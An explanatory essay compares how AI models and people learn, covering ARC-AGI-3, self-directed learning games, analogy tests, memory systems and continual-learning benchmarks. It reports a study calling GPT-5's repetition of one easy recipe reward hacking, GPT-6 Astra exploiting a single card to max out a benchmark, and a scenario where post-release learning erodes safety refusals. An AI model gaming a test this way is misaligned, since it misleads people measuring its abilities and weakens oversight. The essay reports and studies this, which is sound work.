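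Some of the earlier experience may have been very similar to the test. ARC Prize believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its older sets of puzzles on coloured grids. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the numbers ARC Prize uses for them, although the instructions had not mentioned those numbers. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that a program confirms as correct, in which case much of the learning happens before the test.

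Weak evidence suggests that developers have done the same with interactive games. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* described results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

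Scores would still be meaningful if the models had practiced on similar games, because a model has to discover the rules of the hidden games, which the designers tried to make new. But the models would have learned how to approach this type of puzzle, much as an experienced video game player has, whereas the human testers were ordinary members of the public.

Success in these games has not yet carried over to all kinds of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models, including the two in the title, tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Such tasks require more than learning rules quickly, so poor learning may not be the cause. But the failures show that a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is a poor guide to how well a model can do a job.

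ARC Prize plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a player to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

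## Exploring, generalising and learning from others

A player in ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the rules, but the designers have already set the goal of finishing the level. In ordinary life, people also choose what to find out, guess from a single example, apply old ideas to new material and learn from each other. Researchers have reported gaps between people and AI models in all of these skills.

Such reports often confuse whether a model can do a task with whether it does it the way a person would. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) distinguishes the two, concluding that language models match or surpass people on many language tasks but process language quite differently. A score is enough to show that a model can do a task, but researchers need other evidence, such as the kinds of mistakes it makes, to find out how it does it.

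### Choosing what to learn

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game that let learners choose their own goal, whereas most tests assign one. Each of the six potions had a fixed recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. There were four ingredients to choose from, so a random guess had a one in 12 chance of being right for a short recipe and a one in 24 chance for a long one.

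After some practice, the player had 144 turns. On each turn, the player picked a potion, tried a recipe and saw whether it worked. The player then took a surprise test on all six potions. The table shows the averages.

| Learner | Correct while learning | Correct on the test | Picked the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
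| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and kept using it. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player gets by knowing one of the six recipes. People failed more often during the game because they kept trying other potions, but they knew more at the end. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human behavior, didn't behave like people either.

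Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's pattern as reward hacking, which means collecting a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. That seems harsh, because nobody had told the model there would be a test, and repeating a recipe that works is a sensible way to fill flasks. Nobody had told the people about the test either, or paid them extra for learning recipes, so the experiment does show a difference in what people and most of these models do when left to themselves. It is weaker evidence of what the models could do if asked to learn all six recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all of them without being asked.

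The scores also depended on details of the set-up. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and its test score rose to 32% when the researchers had it reason briefly before each choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy during learning rose from 7% to 45% when they replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the game's structure the same. A model that lacked the skill altogether would not improve so much from a change of story.

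The researchers also tried a newer model, GPT-5.4, which played on a website like the one the human participants had used. It got 27% right while learning and 18% on the test, and it often repeated recipes that had already failed. Operating a website may have made the game harder for it. The study included none of the leading models at the end of 2026.

People and models also searched for recipes differently. Many people tried ingredients in the order in which they appeared on the screen, so that they only had to remember the last combination. They did this about 13 times each on average, compared with fewer than four times for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model doesn't need this strategy when its input contains every earlier attempt, but the models still didn't adopt it when the researchers shortened their records to imitate a limited memory.

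### Generalising from one example

In what psychologists call the number game, people are given examples from a secret set of whole numbers between 1 and 100 and judge whether other numbers belong to it. For instance, if 15 is in the set, is 20 in it too? There is no right answer, but people's answers follow a pattern. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared existing data from people with the answers of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for 255 sets of one to four example numbers.

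They used a Bayesian model as a yardstick. It considers many possible sets, including mathematical ones, such as the multiples of 5, and intervals, such as 10 to 20. If a set contains n numbers and someone draws k examples from it at random, the probability of getting those particular examples is:

likelihood = (1/n)^k

The formula gives smaller sets a higher likelihood. If the examples are 2 and 8, "powers of 2" has a likelihood of 1/36, because there are six powers of 2 between 2 and 64. "Even numbers" has a likelihood of 1/2,500, because there are 50 even numbers up to 100. The examples therefore support "powers of 2" about 69 times as strongly as "even numbers". The Bayesian model multiplies each likelihood by a prior for that set. The probability that a new number belongs with the examples is the sum of the probabilities of all the sets that contain it.

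People came fairly close to this pattern even after one example. They considered nearby numbers plausible, as well as numbers that shared a rule with the example, such as other multiples of 5. After one example, o1-mini mostly accepted only the example itself. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 means completely different ones, people were 0.36 away from the Bayesian model on average and o1-mini was 0.56 away. With four examples, o1-mini came about as close as people did.

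Bazigaran and Sohn then removed parts of the Bayesian model to see which version best described o1-mini. The best version ignores the priors and picks the set with the highest likelihood. This explains o1-mini's behaviour when it is given only one example. A set that contains only 15 has a likelihood of 1, which no larger set can match, so a learner without priors will answer "just 15".

That answer could be right, since the secret set could contain only 15. The comparison shows that o1-mini did not generalise as people do, but it can't show that people generalised better. The human pattern is also an average over at least nine people per question, so it may be smoother than any one person's answers.

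The other models in the study, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B, gave less systematic answers than o1-mini. All four date from 2024, and Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of newer ones. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a current model can work out rules from few observations. But those games reward finding the correct rule, while the number game measures how a learner weighs the possible rules before it has enough evidence to identify the correct one.

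### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

Solving an analogy means finding a relation in one case and applying it to another. For example, if "a b" changes to "a c", most people say that "g h" changes to "g i", because they see the change as a step to the next letter. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave puzzles like this to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. They then repeated the puzzles using the Greek alphabet and a made-up alphabet of keyboard symbols, whose order they provided.

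| Solver | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did as well with symbols as with letters, but every model did much worse with symbols. This was partly because some models couldn't reliably find the next or previous symbol in the list. Claude 3.5 usually could when asked only to do that, but it still failed many analogies that depended on it. Models also sometimes copied the change literally and answered "g c", which none of the people did.

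The University of Amsterdam described the four as "today's leading AI models" when it announced the results, but the models were from 2024 and the study was due to appear in a journal in January 2026. The models also had to answer within 10 tokens, so unlike the children, they had no room to work anything out before answering.

Newer models have done far better on a related test. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, put the 26 letters in a scrambled order and gave five models 1,200 problems each. The changes involved neighbouring letters of the new alphabet in half the problems and letters two steps apart in the other half. GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, solved 99% of the first kind and 97% of the second. People in an earlier study solved 51.5% of problems with steps of two.

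GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 59% of the problems with neighbouring letters and 29.5% of those with steps of two. The other three models scored in between. So some language models can now carry an analogy over to an unfamiliar alphabet, though other recent ones still do it badly. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Long and colleagues used familiar letters in a new order, with different puzzles, and tested no children.

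Their scores also don't show how GPT-5.4 solved the problems. Stevenson and colleagues point to earlier work in which GPT-4 solved puzzles with scrambled alphabets by writing and running a program that gave each letter a position number. This method is correct, but they note that it is very different from what a child does.

### Learning by acting and from other people

Children build up a language through active learning, according to the framework of Rowland and colleagues. A one-year-old who points at a dog and hears the word "dog", for example, has chosen what to learn. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* summarises the argument. Children hear, see, touch and smell the same thing at once, and the combined signals help them work out what a word refers to. They also create new chances to learn by putting objects in their mouths, crawling towards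 a toy or pointing at something interesting. What they can learn changes as they begin to crawl and walk.

If this is right, a child learns more from some words than from others. A child who asks about something hears the word for it while already looking at it. Conversation may help in the same way, because an adult can respond to what the child has just misunderstood.

The framework from Rowland and colleagues concerns how children learn language from so little data. They offer it as a basis for future theories, so it doesn't measure how many fewer words a child needs to hear because of pointing. It also doesn't imply that a machine needs a body to learn language, since language models write fluently without one.

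Current models can learn from people in at least one way, by studying recorded lessons. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, built a system that turns video lessons into a textbook for a model whose weights stay fixed. They used 48 YouTube videos on 12 chess openings.

The system first writes questions about each video and keeps those the model can't answer without help. It then drafts chapters from the video's pictures and subtitles, tests the model on the questions again using the chapters, and rewrites the chapters that failed to help. It keeps a new version only if the model gets more answers right. To answer a new question, the model reads the table of contents and opens up to three chapters.

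On 110 multiple-choice questions from videos that the system had not used, GPT-5.2 went from 37% correct to 65% when it used the textbook it had written. Searching the raw subtitles for relevant passages didn't help it. Other models also improved with the textbook, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 48% to 72%. GPT-5.2 then played against itself from fixed opening positions, with one side using the textbook. That side had the better position in 69% of games after three moves and 62.5% after five, according to the chess program Stockfish.

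In a test with another model, a textbook made from both pictures and subtitles led to 72% correct answers, compared with 62% for one made from subtitles alone. This fits Rowland's point about combining the senses, at least for subjects where the teacher often refers to a board.

People seem to need fewer lessons than the models do. Zhao and colleagues watched the videos, answered the same questions and scored higher than the models. They report that a handful of videos, often a single good one, was enough for an opening, whereas the models kept improving up to 48. This is weak evidence, because the researchers designed the test and say their own results aren't representative. However, making the chapters costs only about $0.38 per video, and any number of copies of a model can then use them.

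### Knowing what one doesn't know

A learner that can tell what it doesn't know can ask about it or look it up. Zhao's system finds gaps by testing the model, without relying on the model's own estimate of what it knows. It can also look for a topic in its table of contents and search for new videos if the topic is missing. Both methods work, but they need a set of questions or a list of topics, whereas a person often notices being unsure without either.

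Models can judge their own answers to some extent, and training affects whether they act on that judgement. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on difficult factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. OpenAI argues that models guess because most tests score admitting ignorance the same as a wrong answer.

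GPT-5-thinking-mini gave almost as many correct answers as the other model and made about a third as many errors, because it declined to answer more often. When it did answer, it was still wrong more often than right. The comparison didn't include people, and OpenAI has since replaced both models.

### A checklist of human abilities

Researchers can score a model on each of a list of human abilities instead of testing one suspected weakness at a time. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues proposed this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to correlate in people. The list covers ten abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, each worth 10 points. A system that scored the full 100 points would match a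 well-educated adult.

GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. The total doesn't show this unevenness, and a system could reach 90 without remembering anything from one day to the next. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, since the theory doesn't imply that hearing matters as much as reasoning.

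A deeper problem is that the theory describes differences between people. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test has usually also learned quickly, so an employer can infer something from the score about how that person will cope with a new job. A model can have an enormous vocabulary because of its training set, so the same score is little evidence of how fast it learns. The list is more useful for finding weaknesses than for adding them up. It also has no separate score for choosing goals, where GPT-5 differed so much from people in the potion game.

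### Whether a different route is a deficit

A model can also get the right answer for a reason that no person would think of. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right when it received the grids as text, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. The researchers also asked for the rule in words.

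In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and deleting the first two. This worked for all the examples, but the numbers were arbitrary labels, and the method gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the solver had to pick the middle colour. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found a rule based on the rarest colours and their numbers, but still got the right answer.

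Even the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. With pictures instead of text, o3 got at most 29% of the grids right, but a substantial share of the models' rules expressed the intended idea, so the models often identified the change but failed to draw the result. An accuracy score can therefore overstate or understate a model's understanding.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested each rule on ten new grids, which made accidental successes less likely. They created 1,600 new puzzles and tried them on models that anyone can download. Qwen3.5-27B scored highest, with 63% of grids correct, but each model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Puzzles that needed the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar patterns of activity inside the models even when the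 puzzles looked quite different. This suggests that the models form some general ideas, though they may divide up the puzzles differently from the people who designed them. The study did not test people or any of the leading commercial models.

Beger and colleagues say explicitly that they don't regard an unintended rule as incorrect. One can go further and argue that a different route to the same skill is not a deficit. Sometimes it is an advantage. Lappin describes experiments on long sentences in which a verb has to agree with a noun many words earlier. People lose track as more nouns come in between, while a model that has the whole sentence available can do better. In a second game run by Molinaro and colleagues, about filling fishing nets, people tended to stick with a goal long after a better one had come along, a bias that a model would share if it copied them.

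Lappin is less favourable about reasoning, where he thinks models rely mainly on recognising patterns. His evidence for this comes largely from older systems, such as BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, so it doesn't settle the question for current ones.

The reply is right about skills that hold up when circumstances change, but the method matters when it determines where a skill will fail. Gemini's rule about colour numbers would fail if someone numbered the colours differently, while a rule about top and bottom would still work. Researchers can check for this weakness by changing something that shouldn't matter, as they did with the scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 passed that check, so the difference between its method and a child's gives no reason to doubt its skill at those puzzles.

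The reply doesn't help researchers who use models as substitutes for people, for example to answer surveys or try out an experiment before recruiting participants. They need the model to make the same choices as people, including the bad ones. In the potion game, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best learner, but its runs varied much less than the people did, and its near-perfect test scores would have misled a researcher about what students remember.

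## Keeping what has been learned

An employee who answers customer complaints for a year usually gets better at it without planned training. A released language model doesn't improve this way, because its weights are fixed and it keeps only what the harness saves as text.

A model with good notes will have a record that a customer prefers to write in German, but its German will not have improved. People with severe amnesia can show the opposite pattern, getting better over several days at tracing a shape seen in a mirror without remembering that they have practised.

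### How new training overwrites old skills

The obvious remedy is to train the model on each day's work, but this can damage what it already knows. Suppose a network with only two weights predicts the price of a drink by adding a weight for coffee and a weight for milk, both of which start at 0. It first trains on a coffee with milk, which costs $4. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so both rise to 2. It then trains on a black coffee, which costs $3. This involves only the coffee weight, which rises from 2 to 3. The network now prices black coffee correctly but prices a coffee with milk at $5 instead of $4.

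The network could represent both prices, since weights of 3 and 1 fit them exactly. But the second round of training didn't penalise it for getting the first price wrong. If training alternates between the two drinks, the remaining error halves each time and the weights approach 3 and 1.

Most weights in a language model contribute to many skills at once, so the same thing can happen on a much larger scale. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). In a recent example from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, on facts that had changed in Wikipedia from one month to the next. To limit forgetting, one of their methods uses the previous version of the model as a teacher for the new one. Even with this method, the model's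 score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 after the first update to 0.15 after the third, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Remedies that change the weights

In replay, the developer stores some old training data and mixes it with the new. This protects only the skills the stored data covers, and the developer has to pay to train on that data again. A company that adapts a downloaded model often can't use replay properly because it doesn't have the original training text.

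Another remedy is to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on for each new task. Removing the add-on restores the original model, so the old skills are safe, but a small add-on may not learn much. In the Wikipedia experiment, a method of this kind barely affected the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but didn't improve its knowledge of changed ones.

Nested Learning, which researchers at Google proposed in 2025, lets parts of a network learn at different speeds. In an ordinary language model, one part of each layer responds to every new token but keeps nothing afterwards, and the weights never change after training. The researchers replaced some of these fixed weights with a chain of blocks that keep learning during use. The fastest block updates after every short stretch of text and the slowest only after a long one, so new material can change the fast blocks without immediately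 overwriting the slow ones.

In one test, models learned to translate two languages with very few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that relied on its input lost much of the first language when it learned the second. A model with three speeds of learning did almost as well as if it had studied only one language. But the largest model the researchers built entirely this way had 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading models. Running a model that keeps learning for the public would also be expensive, because each user might need a separate copy, whereas a company can now serve many users at once with a single set of weights.

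### Remedies that store text

The simplest way to preserve experience without changing the weights is to keep everything in the model's input. This loses no detail until the input is full, at about a million tokens for many current models. But for every new task, the model has to process a growing record, most of which may be irrelevant.

Notes and summaries take up less space, but a model can make them less useful by rewriting them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 coloured-grid puzzles that it could already solve without notes. After each puzzle, the model updated a list of lessons using the correct solution. By the tenth round, it could solve only about half of the puzzles when it used the list. When it wrote the lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

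The researchers found three causes. The model grouped puzzles that had little in common, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew lessons that fitted only the examples it had seen. The researchers also tested newer models that could freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model | Without notes | Best result with notes | After 400 steps |
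|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then declined, and only Claude Sonnet 5 ended up performing better than it had without notes. Raw records of earlier attempts generally worked about as well as the lessons drawn from them. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the records and summarising them only occasionally. They compare this to a theory of human memory in which one system quickly stores individual events and another slowly extracts what the events have in common.

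Dedicated memory systems do some of this work. Mem0 picks out facts at every step and later retrieves the ones that seem most relevant, while ACE keeps a playbook of advice that it revises after each task. Mem0 can retrieve the wrong fact, and ACE can turn one lucky success into a general rule.

Despite these faults, some memory is usually better than none. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 30 simulated workdays, and every model did better with each kind of memory than without any. Adding a dedicated memory system to the notes the harness already kept helped less reliably, and made results worse in 11 of 50 cases.

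### Continual Learning Bench

A model with a memory may score well because it was already good at the task. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tried to separate learning from prior ability. They built six series of tasks with hidden regularities that a model couldn't know from its training, and asked experts in each field to check that the tasks were realistic.

| Series | Number of tasks | What a model can learn along the way |
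|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in one program | 19 | How the code is organised |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | Which transmitters exist but are silent at the moment |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 | How different medical studies record the same things |
| Answering questions from a database | 40 | What the tables contain and how they store values |
| Playing poker against one opponent | 120 | The opponent's weaknesses |
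| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How sales grow at each shop |

The database contains product reviews, but its tables have obscure names, and it stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The model can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. A model that retains information about how the database stores prices can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so the model also has to detect that some of what it learned is out of date.

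They run each system twice, once with its memory and once with a fresh start for every task, and calculate:

gain = score with memory − score without memory

To compare different series, they divide the gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without memory) ÷ (maximum score − score without memory)

A system that scores 40% without memory and 55% with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%, which is about the most any system achieved. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the 12 systems from the June paper, with slightly different figures. The table shows the three models the researchers tested with more than one kind of memory. A score of 0 matches GPT-5.4 without memory, and 100% is the maximum.

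| Model | Memory | Score | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Everything in the input | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code harness | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Own notes | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Everything in the input | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Own notes | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14 |
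| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex harness | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Own notes | 0.3% | 8.1% | $13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Everything in the input | −7.6% | 3.6% | $15 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored highest when everything was kept in the input, higher than with systems designed specifically for memory. Asawa and colleagues treat this as their main finding, but the result is less clear for gain. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 produced a larger gain than the full input did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with notes. The paper reports margins of error of up to nine points for GPT-5.4, so chance could explain several of these differences.

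The amount of learning also varied between the series. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with everything in its input, clearly improved at forecasting sales and mapping transmitters, but gained very little from experience in poker, programming or the medical studies. Models often kept a mistaken early conclusion even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

Nobody can yet tell how far a gain of 24% is below human performance, because Snorkel AI is still working on human results for some of the tasks. The test also suits full inputs, since the longest series has only 120 tasks and the tasks in each series are closely related. An office assistant, by contrast, might handle thousands of requests about dozens of subjects.

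### When experience helps

Keeping everything works much less well when the tasks are mixed. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) shuffled the six series together, added 97 customer service conversations from a bank, and tested newer models. With a single shared history, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.17 out of 1, slightly less than the 0.18 it scored without any memory. Its score rose to 0.34 when a language model sorted the tasks into groups with separate histories, and to 0.40 when the sorting model could also choose a different memory system for each group. GPT-5.6 Sol improved similarly, from 0.17 to 0.39 and then 0.46. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping unrelated experience apart. The full system also cost about two thirds less than the shared history, because the model had less to read.

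Experience may also save time without leading to better work. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, series of related machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, agents that had kept their earlier work scored on average 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than the same agents starting afresh. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. The time saved could still be valuable to a company that pays for computing by the hour.

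The order of tasks in a test can hide differences between memory systems. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary series of tasks with series in which later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. Only the second kind clearly showed which memory systems learned new things well. In ordinary series, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made the results worse. A weak result can therefore mean that the earlier tasks offered little that was useful for later ones.

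Difficulty causes a similar problem. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 workplace tasks with five levels each, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. Claude Opus 5 did best, but even with feedback and a second attempt at each level, it passed only 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. Some of these failures may come from poor learning and others from hard assignments, and unlike the gain measure, a completion rate doesn't separate the two.

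*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, compared eight methods and found none that was best for every kind of change. The method in which the old model teaches the new one did best with three unrelated subjects: using software tools, answering finance questions, and biology. It was the only method to finish with no score below its starting level, but it was also the one that damaged the unchanged Wikipedia facts. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, handled changed facts best among the methods that alter the weights, but did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where a sensible answer often turns out wrong by chance.

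A method called GEPA rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. It improved the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology. Instructions can evidently be overwritten much as weights can. These comparisons used Qwen3-8B without reasoning, so the ranking may differ for larger models.

### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* comes closer to practice at a job. A model plays ten games in a row of a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness, and only the better of its last two games counts. One game takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model has to discover the 21 objectives for itself. Its input fills up several times per game and is then summarized, and its own notes are the only reliable way to keep specific information after each summary.

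In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported little evidence that the models learned from experience, and no improvement even over 30 games. An outside audit by Generality Labs that month found that the models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether they would do so without being told.

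GPT-6 Astra then achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one card that let it skip much of the planning the game normally requires. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned it in September so that the test would measure broader learning. One can object to the ban because practice is meant to help players find such cards, but a perfect final score doesn't show that Astra needed practice to find this one.

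Epoch AI measures the effect of practice by subtracting a model's result in a separate run of only two games, both of which count, from its result in the ten-game run. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models achieved two or three more. So some models can now improve with practice even though their weights are fixed.

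Thirteen people also completed the test. The leading models now do better on average than the median person, and occasionally as well as the best person. Comparing how much models and people learned is harder, because people can't forget the game and start again. For people, Epoch AI instead subtracts the result of their first two games. This may make their improvement look larger than it was, because they knew those games would not count.

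### Whether the weights have to change

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks "continual learning" is a strange expression because all learning is continual. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation of it, so whatever an agent learns is an approximation that it has to keep correcting. They also think training on synthetic data is a mistake. They want to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, as the brain does.

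Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop. During training, it occasionally resets a few little-used units of the network to random weights. This addresses a related problem, the gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new in networks that train for a long time. Forgetting is the loss of old skills, so the algorithm's success at keeping networks able to learn is only indirect evidence that forgetting is curable.

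Other people expect better notes and longer inputs to be enough. Suppose a model can take in a million tokens and needs half of them for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of essential notes on each, it can work for 50 days before the notes fill the other half. It can put details in separate files and look them up when necessary. By the time it runs out of space, the developer may have released a better model, which can take over the notes and condense them.

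Claude Opus 5.5's progress at Earthborne Rangers supports this view, but Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments show what can go wrong each time a model condenses its notes. The approach seems most promising for knowledge that people can easily write down, such as a company's rules and its customers' preferences, and less so for skills that even experts find hard to put into words.

A more optimistic group thinks methods for updating the weights are nearly ready, partly because of results like those of Nested Learning. The cost of separate copies would matter less to a large company, which could pay for one version trained on its own documents and share it among its staff. But suitable training data may be scarce, because books and web pages are mostly finished work and seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and improving over several months. Continual Learning Bench can't yet settle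 the matter, because none of the 12 systems on its leaderboard changes its weights.

### Testing a model that keeps learning

Learning after release would also make safety testing harder, because the model people use would no longer be the one testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary programming assistant that refuses to write malicious software when testers ask for it. After release, some users object to its refusals and explain that they are security professionals, which is often true. If the assistant learns from whether users are satisfied, it may gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it. Its safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so learning something unrelated could also weaken that training. Developers could repeat the tests whenever the model had changed by more than a set amount, keep a log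 of what it had learned, or try to confine new learning to a separate part of the network, but none of these methods is fully developed. Notes are easier to deal with, since a person can read them and delete a harmful one. But they can still change how a model behaves, so a test of a model with no notes may be a poor guide to how it will behave after six months of use in an office.

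## What machine speed can and cannot make up for

A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day, from birth to age 80, would read about 7 billion words. A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains more than a thousand times as much text, and one of 100 trillion tokens more than ten thousand times as much, so no one lives long enough to learn the way a language model does. Developers can train models this way because they can process the text on thousands of chips at once and don't have to repeat the training for each user.

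### One training run, many users

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a skill that one copy has is available to all the model's users. People have to learn the skill individually. To see how much difference this makes, suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and training a person for a profession costs $100,000. These are round numbers chosen for the example.

| Number of people to train, or users of the model | Cost of training the people | Cost of training the model | Model's training cost per user |
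|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 million | $1 billion | $1 million |
| 10,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100,000 |
| 1 million | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1,000 |

Training a model for a million users costs a hundredth as much as training a million people, even though the model may need tens of thousands of times more text than a person. The advantage shrinks if the model has to stay as up to date as a person who keeps learning. If the developer trains a replacement every year for 40 years, about the length of a career, the total comes to $40 billion, and training the people costs only 2.5 times as much. These figures exclude the cost of running the model and people's salaries.

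The same arithmetic makes rare skills expensive per user. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a model needs material from at least hundreds of experts for each skill. Paying 300 experts $20,000 each would cost $6 million, which is $6 per user for a million users but $120,000 per user for 50. Specialists in an obscure field may therefore be cheaper to train than a model, unless the model can learn their work from much less material.

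### Ten bits per second

People are also slow at the work itself, by one measure. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human thought and action proceed at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Their first example is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

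Each character counts as only one bit because English is predictable. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

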